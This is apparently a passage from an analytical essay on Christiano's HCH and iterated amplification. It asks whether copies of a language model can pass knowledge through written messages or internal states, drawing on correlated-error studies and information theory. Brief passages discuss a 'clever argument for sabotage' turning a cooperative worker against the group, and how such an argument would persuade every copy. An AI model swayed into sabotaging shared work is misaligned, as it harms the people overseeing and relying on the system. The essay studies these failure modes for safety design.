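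Christiano replied that the state could be spread over many workers, so that none of them needed to hold it all. Suppose a theory says that reality is the only thing that satisfies two constraints, A and B. One worker could handle A, another could handle B, and a third could work with the theory without having either constraint fully in mind. He called it an open question whether this works in general. He thought a worker could do without links across the tree by rerunning the other branch as part of its own work. This is quite a good answer for copies, because the repeated branch should reach much the same result. But the worker still has to know that the other branch contains something worth asking for, and the copy that assumes pounds doesn't know this.

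Repeating branches is extremely wasteful, but Christiano did not need the tree to be efficient. In his scheme, iterated amplification, developers train a model to imitate the answers of a small tree, then build the next tree from that model. Only a few nodes run at a time, and the training compresses the work of the rest into the network. Like the weekly retraining of a firm's model, this training would not help a node in the middle of its task.

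Christiano also conceded part of the point about feel, crediting the argument to Wei Dai. A person may have learned an ability that exists only in their brain and works only on the kind of input the brain was trained on. A tree cannot extract such an ability through short messages and would have to relearn it from scratch. If the ability depended on facts about the outside world, the tree would also have to get those from the world again. Christiano did not regard this as fatal, because he wanted to know whether people who had never had the training could still reach the same level by working together. Copies of a model are better placed than his human workers because they all have any ability that came from training, so his concession applies only to a feel that one copy has acquired since.

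He then asked whether modern science had developed any understanding that would let one long-lived person answer questions that many short-lived people could not answer by sharing that understanding among themselves.

### Calculus as a test

Yudkowsky once offered calculus as the example. Christiano rejected it, arguing that anything people can formalise is easy to distribute. In his view, intuition only lets people reach the same conclusions they would reach with the formal rules, but faster.

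Differentiation supports him. To differentiate *x*² sin *x* with the product rule, a node needs the derivatives of *x*² and sin *x*, so it asks one copy for each. It then uses the rule to combine their answers, 2*x* and cos *x*, into 2*x* sin *x* + *x*² cos *x*. Neither the node nor the two copies need any intuition for calculus to do this.

Integration is less mechanical. Integration by parts rewrites an integral as ∫ *u* d*v* = *uv* − ∫ *v* d*u*, but someone has to choose which part of the expression to call *u*. For ∫ *x*eˣ d*x*, choosing *u* = *x* gives *x*eˣ − eˣ, plus a constant, in one step. Choosing *u* = eˣ produces a harder integral, with *x*² in it. A practised student sees the right choice immediately. A tree without that intuition can send each choice to a different copy and keep whichever succeeds, so Christiano is still right in principle. This can take a lot of searching,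 which he accepted. A problem with ten steps and three options at each has 59,049 possible paths. He also warned that a search powerful enough to replace insight might turn up a false solution that fools whoever checks it.

Christiano's condition, though, is that people *can* formalise the idea, and in the middle of a piece of research nobody has done so yet. Mathematicians used calculus for well over a century before they had a rigorous definition of a limit. During that time they could pass on rules and worked examples, but not a full account of when the rules were safe to use. This is probably the nearest calculus comes to the state Christiano asked for, but it isn't a decisive example, because the rules and worked examples evidently conveyed a good deal and later mathematicians did supply the missing definitions. Those mathematicians, however, had whole careers to absorb the subject.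 A node whose idea is only half formed when its day ends can hand over only what it has managed to write down.

Calculus is an easy case for copies of a present-day model. It is already in their weights, so one copy does not have to send it to another. A fair test would need mathematics that was not in the model's training data and that one copy had begun to understand but could not yet define.

### The saxophone and its replies

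Patel's saxophone lesson, in which each pupil inherits only written notes, is almost entirely about feel, but he had other kinds of work in mind too. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes how his human editors became extremely good by noticing many small things for themselves and thinking hard about what his audience liked and what excited him. Models could tidy up a transcript, but he still hired a person to do it because he couldn't get a model to learn his preferences over time. He expected summarizing such experience in text to be "brittle" outside software engineering.

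When Patel's coding assistant undid an optimisation, it had lost only the reason for a decision, which one more sentence in its summary would have preserved. But if Patel is right about the saxophone, further written instructions would not have helped the next pupil.

He later strengthened the claim in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), where he says that even an endless queue of pupils could not produce any text that would let one of them play proficiently at the first attempt. He argues that the experience has to accumulate in a brain at some point, and he thinks the same is true of many skills that AIs will need at work.

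Their examples differ in whether a worker can stop to get help, so this contradicts Christiano, who relies on an unlimited number of workers, less than it seems to. A saxophonist has to get the breath right in the moment and cannot consult a thousand helpers, while a node working on an integral can. Much office work probably falls in between. A tree of workers might eventually turn Patel's taste in paragraphs into rules, but it would need many rules, and someone would have to discover them from his reactions.

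The way companies train models is indirect evidence for Patel's view. In December 2025 Patel pointed to a supply chain of firms that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He argued that this effort would make little sense if models were close to learning the way people do. Many firms can use these skills, unlike the knack of reading one laboratory's slides.

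Others disagreed about how serious the problem was. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel on the podcast some months later, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had sounded more hopeful in August 2025. Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, called it a "Skill Issue" and said that the limits existed only for people who weren't fully using the technology. He thought the hundred-plus hours Patel had mentioned spending on his tools were too few. Miessler may be right that a more experienced user would get better results, but Patel's objection is that the model starts afresh each time, however skilled the user is.

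A more direct reply is that better notes may be enough. In one version of this idea, a model gathers perhaps a dozen novels' worth of information during a task, all of which fits in its context, and then writes short memories, good summaries and detailed documentation for later runs. A typical memory might record that a company prefers to communicate in German, which is the kind of fact that notes can clearly carry. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* suggested a more interesting note, in which a model reminds itself where to look first when it next meets a certain kind of bug. Before the model wrote this down, it would have been part of the model's feel for the program. So some of that feel can be put into words, at least after it has proved useful.

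Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought such notes were inadequate for what he called "real" continual learning. He granted that a language model can, in a trivial sense, do anything through its context, since it could follow the steps of any computer program without understanding what the program does. Christiano's answer about calculus relies on a very similar ability, because a node can apply a formal rule without understanding it. Unlike Byrnes, Christiano considers this ability enough, provided the tree can be as large and slow as it needs to be.

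## The case that a common background is not enough

HCH could still fail even if copies could write perfect messages, so that the second copy in the invoicing example learned everything the first had found out, including the pence and the rejected tax table. The cause might be the training that all the copies share, or the way they divide the work.

### Skills that need the whole problem

A model can have a skill in its weights and still be unable to use it on a fragment of a task. Wei Dai gives the example of someone who has learned to translate by seeing many English phrases with their French versions. They can translate a new sentence without knowing how they do it, but only by reading the whole sentence and letting the translation come to mind. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepts that this is a problem for his scheme, in which no translator would look at an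 entire sentence.

The French sentence "Elle a posé un lapin à son avocat" means that she stood her lawyer up. Its literal meaning is that she put down a rabbit, and *avocat* can also mean an avocado. Every node may know the idiom, but if one receives only *un lapin* and another only *son avocat*, neither has reason to use that knowledge, so sharing it doesn't help.

Sending the whole sentence would solve this, but then one node would be doing the whole task. Christiano wanted to keep the pieces small partly because time was short and partly because he worried that some message, such as a clever argument for sabotage, might turn a cooperative worker against the group. He hoped that very simple questions could not contain such an attack. He felt fairly safe assuming that a set of about 10⁸ possible questions contained no attacks, but not a set of 10³⁰. A worker limited to 10⁸ different questions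 could not read most sentences whole.

Present-day models don't have this restriction. They can read a long document at once, so a tree of them doesn't need to cut up a sentence. Science is a harder case. Christiano allows that a scientist's training may be useful only to someone who holds an entire hypothesis in mind, and the hypothesis and its evidence together may be too large for any one node.

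He had given the problem a mathematical form in an appendix to a 2016 post. Suppose a person's brain contains a random function *f*, which gives 0 or 1 for every possible string of bits. The only way to use *f* is to read the person a string, one bit per second, and hear the answer. If the whole procedure lasts *N* seconds, copies of this person can evaluate *f* on any string of up to *N* bits, but not on any longer string. With *N* = 3, they can find *f*(101) and *f*(011), but neither value helps them find *f*(1011), because the function is random. Even a billion copies could only guess, although each has the complete function in their head.

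The example proves that such a limit can exist but not that it often matters, because real skills are not random functions and parts of a sentence do give clues to the whole. Christiano thought that whether the limit mattered depended on what *f* contained. If *f* held only random bits, any other random bits would do as well, but if it held information about how to act effectively, a system without it might lose out to one that had it.

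Christiano answers Dai that he would keep dividing tasks and accept the loss. Translation will get worse, and after enough rounds the system may have no knowledge of French and be able to recommend only a dictionary. Christiano calls the remaining worker an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common questions. He asks whether enough of these workers together could still become arbitrarily capable by building abilities from scratch and learning from outside sources. For the rabbit sentence, one worker could look up *lapin*, find the idiom in the dictionary, and ask another worker whether the verb is *poser*.

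In another example from 2016, a tree has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, but its members are copies of a person who works for one day and has never encountered calculus. Nobody starting from there might be able to understand the theory in a day. In that case, the understanding would have to be spread over many copies, who would somehow need to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano said this sounded like a hard problem.

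Even if the tree succeeded, he would be conceding a point in the dispute about apprenticeship, because a tree that has to rebuild an ability from a dictionary gains nothing from all its members already having it.

Dai took the objection further, because he thought dividing a task is itself a skill like translation. A worker has to understand a request before splitting it, and people do this with knowledge they cannot inspect. He expected workers who see only small pieces to take language too literally, often without noticing that it was ambiguous. A copy will probably understand "keep the change small" as its author did if it reads the whole request, but it may not if it is asked only whether eleven lines is a small change. Christiano suggested that the tree could use texts and people outside it to learn how to interpret requests, but Dai couldn't see what advantage this had over training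 a model on those sources directly.

### The same mistakes in every copy

Wentworth argued that people who lack the knowledge to answer a question often can't solve the problem by asking someone who has it. Someone who doesn't know enough about a field to tell real expertise from "prestigious fakery" very likely can't tell who else can judge it either, and the same difficulty arises at every further step. Asking a copy of oneself would help even less, because the copy would fall for the same fakery.

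*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates this with fifteen models that are not even copies of each other. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Christiano distinguishes failures that a larger group can fix from those it can't. If he went wrong at random on one day in a million, a large group of his copies could be far more reliable than he is, because two of them would very rarely go wrong at once. But if a particular argument would persuade him to sabotage the work, showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a similar result about voting. When shared influences merely add noise, the majority still converges on the truth as members are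 added, though more slowly. Adding members doesn't help in cases that make the whole committee wrong together.

A standard formula gives a rough estimate of how much agreement between copies is worth. If *n* voters make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their vote is worth about as much as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent voters. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts at a problem count as 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would count as only 3.3. The example of eight attempts is from *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which came out of a mathematics competition for AI systems. The paper reports that the obvious remedy, telling each run of the model to use a different strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, did not work.

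Li and Hai (2026) compared copies of one model with different models in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They had 28 models judge 1,557 cases on whether evidence supported a claim, a mathematical solution was correct, a program worked, or an answer was true rather than a common misconception. Each model voted once at a setting that minimises randomness and three times at a setting that allows some. Li and Hai then estimated how strongly each pair of voters tended to fail on the same cases, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means they fail together.

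Separate runs of one model scored 0.84 on average, with a median of 1.00. Pairs of openly available models from different families scored about 0.6. Taking the majority of three runs of one model reduced the average loss by only 0.001, on a scale where rejecting every good case would give a loss of 1.

Li and Hai also calculate how often a majority vote would be wrong with an unlimited number of equally accurate and equally correlated voters. The probability is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ), where *p* is the accuracy of one voter, ρ is the correlation on their scale, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each voter is wrong 20% of the time, the majority would still be wrong about 18% of the time at a correlation of 0.84, and about 14% at 0.6, even with unlimited voters. If the voters were independent, the error would approach zero. Real committees are less uniform, so these figures are only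 a guide, but they suggest that asking more copies the same question helps very little.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It used models to predict how individual people would vote. Claude made the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. For the group of voters that the models predicted least accurately, five runs were statistically no better than one.

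Errors also overlap between different models, the natural alternative to copies of one model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 349 models on one leaderboard to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models on another to 14,042 questions. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against one third by chance. For the 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often. So did accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs, which suggests that the overlap may increase as models improve.

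Recent models sometimes differ a lot on longer tasks. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16% for research tasks and 21% for coding. Kim and colleagues used a different measure, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but such a low overlap leaves room for one model to catch another's mistakes. Who made the models is a poor guide to which ones will catch each other's mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found more similar errors between a Gemma model and a large Qwen model than between two Qwen models of different sizes.

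It is harder to say whether a second model is worth adding. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that produced the work found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The second model may simply have been the better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the best outside model. Song also could not verify some records of the same-model reviews, so the result needs repeating.

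HCH could use several models, but their training would differ, so the argument that the nodes need no apprenticeship would no longer apply in full. A node that could safely send short messages to a copy of itself might have to send longer ones to a different model.

A better reply for copies is that in most of these experiments every run received the same question and material, whereas nodes in HCH usually receive different ones. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains why a model can usefully check its own work when its inputs differ. The checker can compare several finished attempts and investigate where they disagree. It can also concentrate on one claim, or take steps that no earlier run took, such as looking up a source or repeating a calculation.

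In the invoicing example, a copy that assumes pounds will probably approve a function written by another copy with the same assumption. A third copy that runs the function on a real order and gets a total of 1799.1 pence can see that something is wrong. All three would have made the same wrong guess from the function alone, because the guess came from their weights, but the order gives the third copy evidence in its context that the others lacked.

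*VeriHarness* adds that shared blind spots can persist if nobody examines the claim or if the available evidence cannot settle it. A copy can test a program by running it, but it often has no comparable test for a philosophical argument or a twenty-year plan. Wentworth's objection seems strongest for such questions, where a copy has little except its own judgement for recognising that an expert is a fraud.

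### Practice that continues after training

All the copies lack knowledge that did not exist when their training ended. If Collins is right that people get collective knowledge by living in a society, they presumably have to keep living there to keep that knowledge current, because the society's practices change. Someone who learned to cycle in Amsterdam thirty years ago and then moved away would know the city's old habits but not the ones cyclists have developed since. A model's training likewise ends on a particular date, which is the same for every copy.

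A tree that ran for long enough could also develop its own practices, just as people in a firm gradually settle what counts as a finished answer, which abbreviations everyone will understand and which shortcuts have caused trouble before. New employees pick these up from the people around them, but each new node in a tree starts with the same habits as the first, whatever earlier nodes have discovered.

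Iterated amplification, Christiano's plan for training such systems, does provide a way to update them, in a step he calls distillation. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical post about the plan, writes the procedure as

A[*n* + 1] = Distil(Amplify(*H*, A[*n*])).

Here *H* is a person and A[*n*] is the current model. Amplify means letting the person answer questions with help from many copies of that model. Distil means training a new, faster model to give the answers this group would give.

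Christiano illustrates the first step with the question of whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. The model alone replies that it doesn't know. The person therefore asks how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. After training on many examples like this, the next model should be able to answer such a question in one step. Every new copy then has in its weights what the person and the earlier copies had to work out in their contexts.

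Training a new model to imitate earlier answers is a better solution than writing a long set of notes, because the model might acquire a habit that no node ever described. If thousands of repairs to billing programs began with a check of the currency unit, later copies could start making that check without being instructed to. An apprentice learns in a similar way, but one round of training teaches every copy at once.

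Shared training can also teach all the copies the same mistake. If the tree's answers contain a shared error, training on those answers will probably preserve it, and the copies in the next tree may assume it is correct. The person in each round offers some protection but can correct only the errors they recognise.

New practices in the outside world have to reach the tree before distillation can spread them. The person in each round can bring in some of them, and the system can look for others, but it would not learn from a thousand rounds of training on its own answers that the cyclists of Amsterdam had changed their habits. Between rounds, news of any change still has to reach the tree's nodes through messages.

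### Where to divide the problem

Well-trained workers with up-to-date knowledge can still fail if the problem is badly divided. Wentworth attributes the failures of large organisations mainly to a scarcity of good interfaces, meaning places to split a problem so that the people working on one part need to know little about the others. He based the idea largely on his own experience in and around organisations that were trying to grow, and thought that anyone who could find good interfaces reliably and at scale would make a great deal of money.

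Some problems divide into obvious parts. In a discussion of HCH, one commenter imagined choosing where to buy a house with the help of many clones. Each clone would examine one feature of one neighbourhood, such as its safety or the price per square foot. Others would combine these reports into a judgement of each neighbourhood, and a knockout contest between pairs of neighbourhoods would decide the winner. This works well if the buyer already knows which features matter and the features don't affect each other much, but less well if, for example, a long walk to the shops would be fine in a town with good buses and unbearable in one without.

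If a model is bad at dividing a new kind of problem into parts, every copy will be equally bad at it, whatever its role, and the copies are likely to judge each other's divisions reasonable.

Wentworth thought the danger was greatest at the top, because only the person asking the first question knows what they want. If the question doesn't express that, no one further down can correct it. He had repeatedly seen software teams build the wrong thing even after a boss explained the whole problem in reasonable detail. Organisations that exist to inform one decision-maker, such as government intelligence agencies, seemed to him no less dysfunctional than others.

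Evidence from business doesn't settle how serious this is. Someone pointed out to Wentworth that the sale value of start-ups from the investor Y Combinator rises roughly in proportion to their number of employees. Wentworth replied that success leads firms to hire, and gave the example of Instagram, which by his recollection had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. Another participant guessed from a handful of projects that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so a hundred people achieve about ten times as much as one. Even if this is right, it is weak evidence about HCH, because some members of those teams may have done very large parts of the work themselves, which a node is not allowed to do.

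The most detailed reply to Wentworth concedes much of his account of real organisations but denies that HCH has to be efficient. Its author suggested that a tree could devote over 99% of its effort to avoiding mistakes. The first node could send a hard question, whole and unaltered, to something like a scientific community, in which many teams try different approaches, criticise each other's work and fail more often than they succeed. A node could ask about instructions it found ambiguous and look up earlier context through pointers to the work of the node above. The author also proposed redundancy, with several nodes doing the same job.

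In the invoicing example, a pointer could lead the second copy to the customer's complaint, which might show that the function was never the problem. Shah's idea of training every copy in one protocol could make following such pointers routine. Redundancy is the weaker part of the proposal when the nodes are copies, because ten teams that share a blind spot may all divide the problem in the same bad way. The author imagined a tree built on a hand-picked team of people with carefully selected tools, so each node would at least start with several points of view.

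Wentworth was not persuaded. He argued that if the defence against every new problem is that the humans in the tree can take another precaution, there must be a long unstated list of precautions, and the plan should include it from the start. Asking the tree to write the list doesn't help unless one can tell that the list is complete, and a person who doesn't know which questions matter won't notice that one is missing. He admitted that the same is true of a person thinking alone, but that person has no better option.

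The other participant accepted that such a list exists and said that capable people belong in the system because nobody could write it all down beforehand. He was fairly confident that a team he chose, with access to its own HCH, would find the necessary precautions within a couple of weeks. He was less sure about the models that developers might train by iterated amplification, because those models could not use such elaborate structures.

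## What a written message can carry between two copies

The second copy in the invoicing example never sees the program's files, so it can learn about them only from the first copy's message. A simple model of this exchange shows how much the message can convey, and how much the first copy can leave out because the two copies share the same training.

### The message and the loss

Call the weights *w*. Both copies have them. The sender also has its context *c*, from which it writes a message *m*, and the receiver has to answer from *w* and *m* alone. Let *S*(*w*, *c*) be the average score of a copy that has the whole context, and *S*(*w*, *m*) the average score of a copy that has only the message. Then

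loss = *S*(*w*, *c*) − *S*(*w*, *m*).

If a copy that has read the files repairs the discount function correctly nine times in ten, and a copy with only the message does so six times in ten, the loss is 0.3. Both copies have the same weights, so better training can raise both scores without closing the gap.

Information theory limits what the message can achieve. Let *Y* be the correct answer, and let *I*(*Y*; *C*) be the number of bits by which the context reduces uncertainty about it. The sender makes the message from the context and nothing else, so the data processing inequality applies:

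*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) argues that one agent with the full context can in principle always do at least as well as a group that passes messages. The single agent could write the message itself, then ignore the context and answer exactly as the receiver would.

Suppose the only thing in doubt is whether the program uses pounds or pence, and an outsider would think each equally likely. The context settles this, so it supplies one bit of information. A message conveys that bit if it includes "in pence", but not if it leaves out the unit. The inequality therefore allows a message to lose nothing, either by containing everything relevant to the answer or by reproducing the context.

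Real scores can also depart from the pattern. According to *PACE* (2026), the bound holds in practice only if the total reasoning budget is fixed and the single agent reasons no worse over a long context than over a short one. A copy that has read two hundred functions may miss a fact in its context. A fresh copy with a short, clear message may then do better, which makes the loss negative. The inequality also covers only the information in the message. A receiver that can open a file through a pointer, or run the program, may get information the sender never had.

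How close a message comes to the limit depends partly on which model writes it. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) studies systems in which one model summarizes a text and another answers from the summary. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 conveyed 5.5 times as much information per token (a word or part of a word) as the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Copies of a stronger model should therefore lose less information, even in messages of the same length. Longer messages can also help. In *TeamGym* (2026), where agents with different information make joint decisions, the success rate rose from 55.3% to 78.6% as the maximum message length increased from 32 to 128 tokens, and then levelled off.

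### What the receiver can fill in

Shared training shortens messages because the receiver can predict part of their content. If the receiver already assigns a fact probability *p*, stating it takes about −log₂(*p*) bits in an ideal code. That is 0.15 bits at *p* = 0.9, one bit at *p* = 0.5, and about 10 bits at *p* = 0.001. If a fresh copy assigns probability 0.9 to amounts being in pounds and 0.1 to their being in pence, telling it that they are in pence takes 3.3 bits.

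An ideal code uses shorter messages for content to which the receiver assigns a higher probability, so the sender has to know the receiver's probabilities. A copy can calculate them, at least in principle, by running the same weights without its own context.

Names are the clearest case of a message that relies on shared training. The three words "integrate by parts" are enough for a copy because the explanation is already in its weights. If the copy thinks a thousand methods equally likely, picking out this one takes about 10 bits, whereas explaining it to someone who had never seen it would take a page. A method that the sender devised an hour ago has no name that a copy would recognise, so the sender has to explain it in full.

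English is far from an ideal code, so these numbers rank facts by how much information it takes to convey them, but do not predict the length of real messages. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) puts the capacity of a single token at 15 to 17 bits at most. At that capacity, the unit of currency should need only a fraction of a token, but "all amounts are in pence" uses several.

Facts the receiver already expects take few bits to send, but they still take some. Twenty independent facts, each with probability *p* = 0.9, take only about 3 bits altogether. But if the sender leaves them all out and the receiver makes its best guess each time, the chance that every guess is right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The sender can safely leave a fact out only after checking that the receiver will guess it correctly.

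A sender that overlooks the pence has in effect used its own probability, *p*(fact | *w*, *c*), which is close to 1, instead of the receiver's, *p*(fact | *w*, *m*). Unlike a person, the sender can check for this by giving its draft to a fresh copy of itself and seeing how that copy attempts the repair. If the function comes back rounding to two decimal places, the sender can see what it forgot to mention. HCH permits this, since any node can ask a subquestion. But the test requires an extra run for each draft, and it reveals only the omissions that affect the trial. If the trial order divided evenly, for example, the test might not reveal that the draft left out the firm's rule about rounding in the customer's favour.

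### What no amount of training can fill in

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, separate two reasons why words can leave their meaning uncertain. In their model, a speaker with some meaning in mind chooses words that suit the context. The uncertainty that remains for someone who has only the words is

*H*(meaning | words) = *H*(meaning | words, context) + *I*(meaning; context | words).

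Cheng and Cotterell divide a message's ambiguity into the part that would remain even for a listener who knew the whole situation and the part that the situation would clear up. They borrow Wittgenstein's example of a builder who shouts "Slab!" on a construction site. His workmates bring him one because they can see what he is doing. Cheng and Cotterell prove that the total ambiguity limits how often any reader of the words alone can recover the intended meaning, no matter how much text that reader has learned from.

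In the invoicing example, "keep the change small" could mean three things. If the wording makes all three equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If a reviewer's comment in the sender's context settles which one is meant, a receiver without that comment has at best a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly, even with identical weights.

Cheng and Cotterell count the speaker's identity as part of the context, so a copy, which shares the speaker's habits, is still better placed to understand a message than an arbitrary reader. Their model assumes that speaker and listener are in the same situation. They note that people in different situations may have to go back and forth to repair misunderstandings, which nodes in HCH cannot do.

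### Notes to oneself and messages to friends

The nearest human equivalent of a message to a copy is a note to oneself. Fussell and Krauss (1989) had students describe nonsense figures, either for their own later use or for another reader, and later asked them to match descriptions to figures. The students did best with their own descriptions, less well with those that others had written for a reader, and worst with those that others had written for themselves.

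This supports the idea that a similar mind needs fewer words, but it probably overstates the benefit for copies. The students had seen the figures before, and reading their own words may have revived the memory. A fresh copy shares the sender's training but has never seen its files, so the message cannot remind it of them.

Familiarity can also make writers careless. Savitsky and colleagues (2011) asked people to convey particular meanings with ambiguous phrases. The speakers overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. The researchers suggested that people have to keep track of what a stranger might not know, but relax with someone close. A model writing to its own copy might make the same mistake, though the experiment can't show whether models do. The mistake would be more understandable in a model, because its guesses about the reader are good on everything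 except the task at hand.

### Putting learned rules into words

A language model can also pick up a rule from examples in its context, without any change to its weights. After reading fifty old invoices, the first copy may round discounts as the firm does, even though the rule isn't written in any document. To pass the rule on in a sentence, the copy first has to work out what the rule is, whereas it could state a fact as soon as it thought of it.

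*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) tested this on simple rules about text. A version of GPT-3 often mentioned the right words but gave the wrong rule. When the rule was that the input did not contain the word "suffix", its answer was that the input contained "suffix" and a word starting with "s". Other answers were nearly right, such as one that included the repetition of "bat" but not the requirement that the word occur at least three times. The model could also produce rules unlike any in its training data, so it wasn't merely reciting. GPT-3 is old, and current models should do much better on rules this simple, but near misses matter between copies because a receiver has no reason to doubt a rule that is almost right, and may do worse with it than with its own guess.

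A little algebra shows why a rule can affect behaviour without being available as a sentence. A layer of a model multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, *W*. Suppose that it would receive the list *a* without the context and receives *a*′ with it. The same output would result from *a* if the weights were slightly different:

*Wa*′ = (*W* + Δ*W*)*a*, where Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖².

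Multiplying Δ*W* by *a* confirms this, because the result is *W*(*a*′ − *a*), exactly the difference the context made. For that one input, reading the context has the same effect on the layer as a temporary change of weights.

Two copies that have read different things therefore behave somewhat like two models with different training, even though their stored weights match. This supports the view that a copy builds up the important knowledge during its task. The sender cannot simply extract the change, Δ*W*, and send it, because Δ*W* depends on *a* and so differs from one question to the next.

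The receiver would go through the same temporary change if it read the same fifty invoices in the same order. So when a copy has learned something it can't state reliably, its best message may be the examples themselves, if they fit, perhaps with its attempt at the rule.

### Sending internal states instead of text

Several groups have tried sending a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while reading, instead of words. Liu, who reviews eighteen such works, compares the 15 to 17 bits of a token with more than 40,000 bits of raw capacity in a single internal state. The comparison overstates the advantage of internal states, because a state may carry less information than its capacity allows. Liu also points out that a message can contain many tokens.

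Sending internal states to a copy can't add information to the full text of the sender's context. The sender computes those states from its weights *w* and context *c*, so the data processing inequality applies to them as it does to text. A receiver with the same weights could compute the same states by reading the same context. Sending states may still work better than a short written message, or save the work of writing and rereading.

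Identical weights make it much easier for agents to share stored states directly. *Agent Primitives* (2026) uses only agents that run on the same model, because joining one agent's states to another's works only when their parameters match. *KVComm* (2025) allows either two instances of one model or two fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Models with less in common usually need a trained translator between them.

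*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) reports one of the few tests that compare text with internal states as ways for true copies to communicate. In the Countries task, one copy of a Llama model read a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and another had to name the country Alice was in. In Tip Sheets, the first copy read financial news and the second had to choose a company to invest in. Ramesh and Li either had the first copy write a message or replaced the second copy's internal state at the last token of its prompt with one from the first copy. For comparison, they also gave both prompts to a single copy.

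| Model and task | No message | Written message | Internal state | One copy with both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, Countries | 0% | 69% | 78% | 84% |
| Llama 3B, Tip Sheets | 38.6% | 74.3% | 90% | 100% |
| Llama 8B, Countries | 2% | 77% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama 8B, Tip Sheets | 54.3% | 85.7% | 95.7% | 100% |

The loss defined above is the last column minus the second. For the smaller model on Countries it is 15 points, and sending an internal state recovers 9 of them. The written messages left out something useful, but text could have carried it. The sender's whole context was one sentence, and if the sender had copied it word for word, the receiver would have had essentially the same text as the single copy in the last column. The loss came from what the small model wrote, and the best result in every row came from plain text.

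Ramesh and Li used different models for their reasoning tests because two copies that read the same prompt compute the same internal states, so passing those states between them would add no information. Passing internal states between a 3B and an 8B Llama model matched or beat written debate on six of seven question sets. On the seventh, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, debate scored 75% and internal states 64%.

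How much a receiver needs from the sender depends heavily on what the receiver can already see. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Qwen3-4B read a GSM8K problem and pass its stored states to another copy. They divided the states into 288 groups and blanked out some of them. When the receiver could also see the problem, it scored 88.3% with 10 groups kept and 91.7% with all of them. It did equally well with 10 groups chosen at random, so it was probably relying mostly on its own processing of the problem. When it couldn't see the problem, its accuracy stayed low with as many as 150 groups kept and reached 83.4% with 250.

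According to the bit-cost argument, a message needs to supply only what the receiver lacks. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) applies this principle in a translator between models, which sends a summary of the information the receiver doesn't have. In early experiments with different contexts, the translator was 8.5 times as fast as communication by text.

The main experiments by Chen and colleagues used six pairings of Qwen3 models of different sizes, with a trained translator. When both models could see the question, internal states did better than text on the three sets of problems that resembled the translator's training. On MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, the gain was between 6 and 22.4 points. Text did better on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, in all six pairings, and on medical questions in five. Since the receiver had the whole question, the gains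 don't show that text had lost part of it. The translator's training on similar problems may explain some of the gains.

The gap was much wider when the receiver could not see the question. On GSM8K, receivers scored between 19% and 57% with text and between 82% and 91% with internal states, although text did better in three of the six pairings on MATH-500. The text baseline seems unusually weak. With Qwen3-14B as the sender, the receivers got 21% and 23% of a set of multiple-choice science questions right, about what they would get by guessing among four options. Qwen3-14B answers 92.6% of those questions correctly by itself, so the receivers could have scored almost as well if it had reliably sent its answer with the option's letter. Badly written messages are a real problem, but these results are little evidence of how much a good message could carry.

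A third experiment rules out omission as an explanation. Two senders each read different documents, and a third model had to answer a question that required both sets. In the text condition, the senders forwarded their documents in full. With an 8B sender and a 4B receiver, the receiver gave exactly the right answer 23.8% of the time from text and 56% from internal states. A single 4B model given all the same documents was right 35.9% of the time. The text receiver and the single model had the same evidence in different arrangements, so the difference between them cannot come from missing content. In the message model's terms, the text receiver had the information and failed to use it. The translator used for internal states had 5,000 steps of training on this task.

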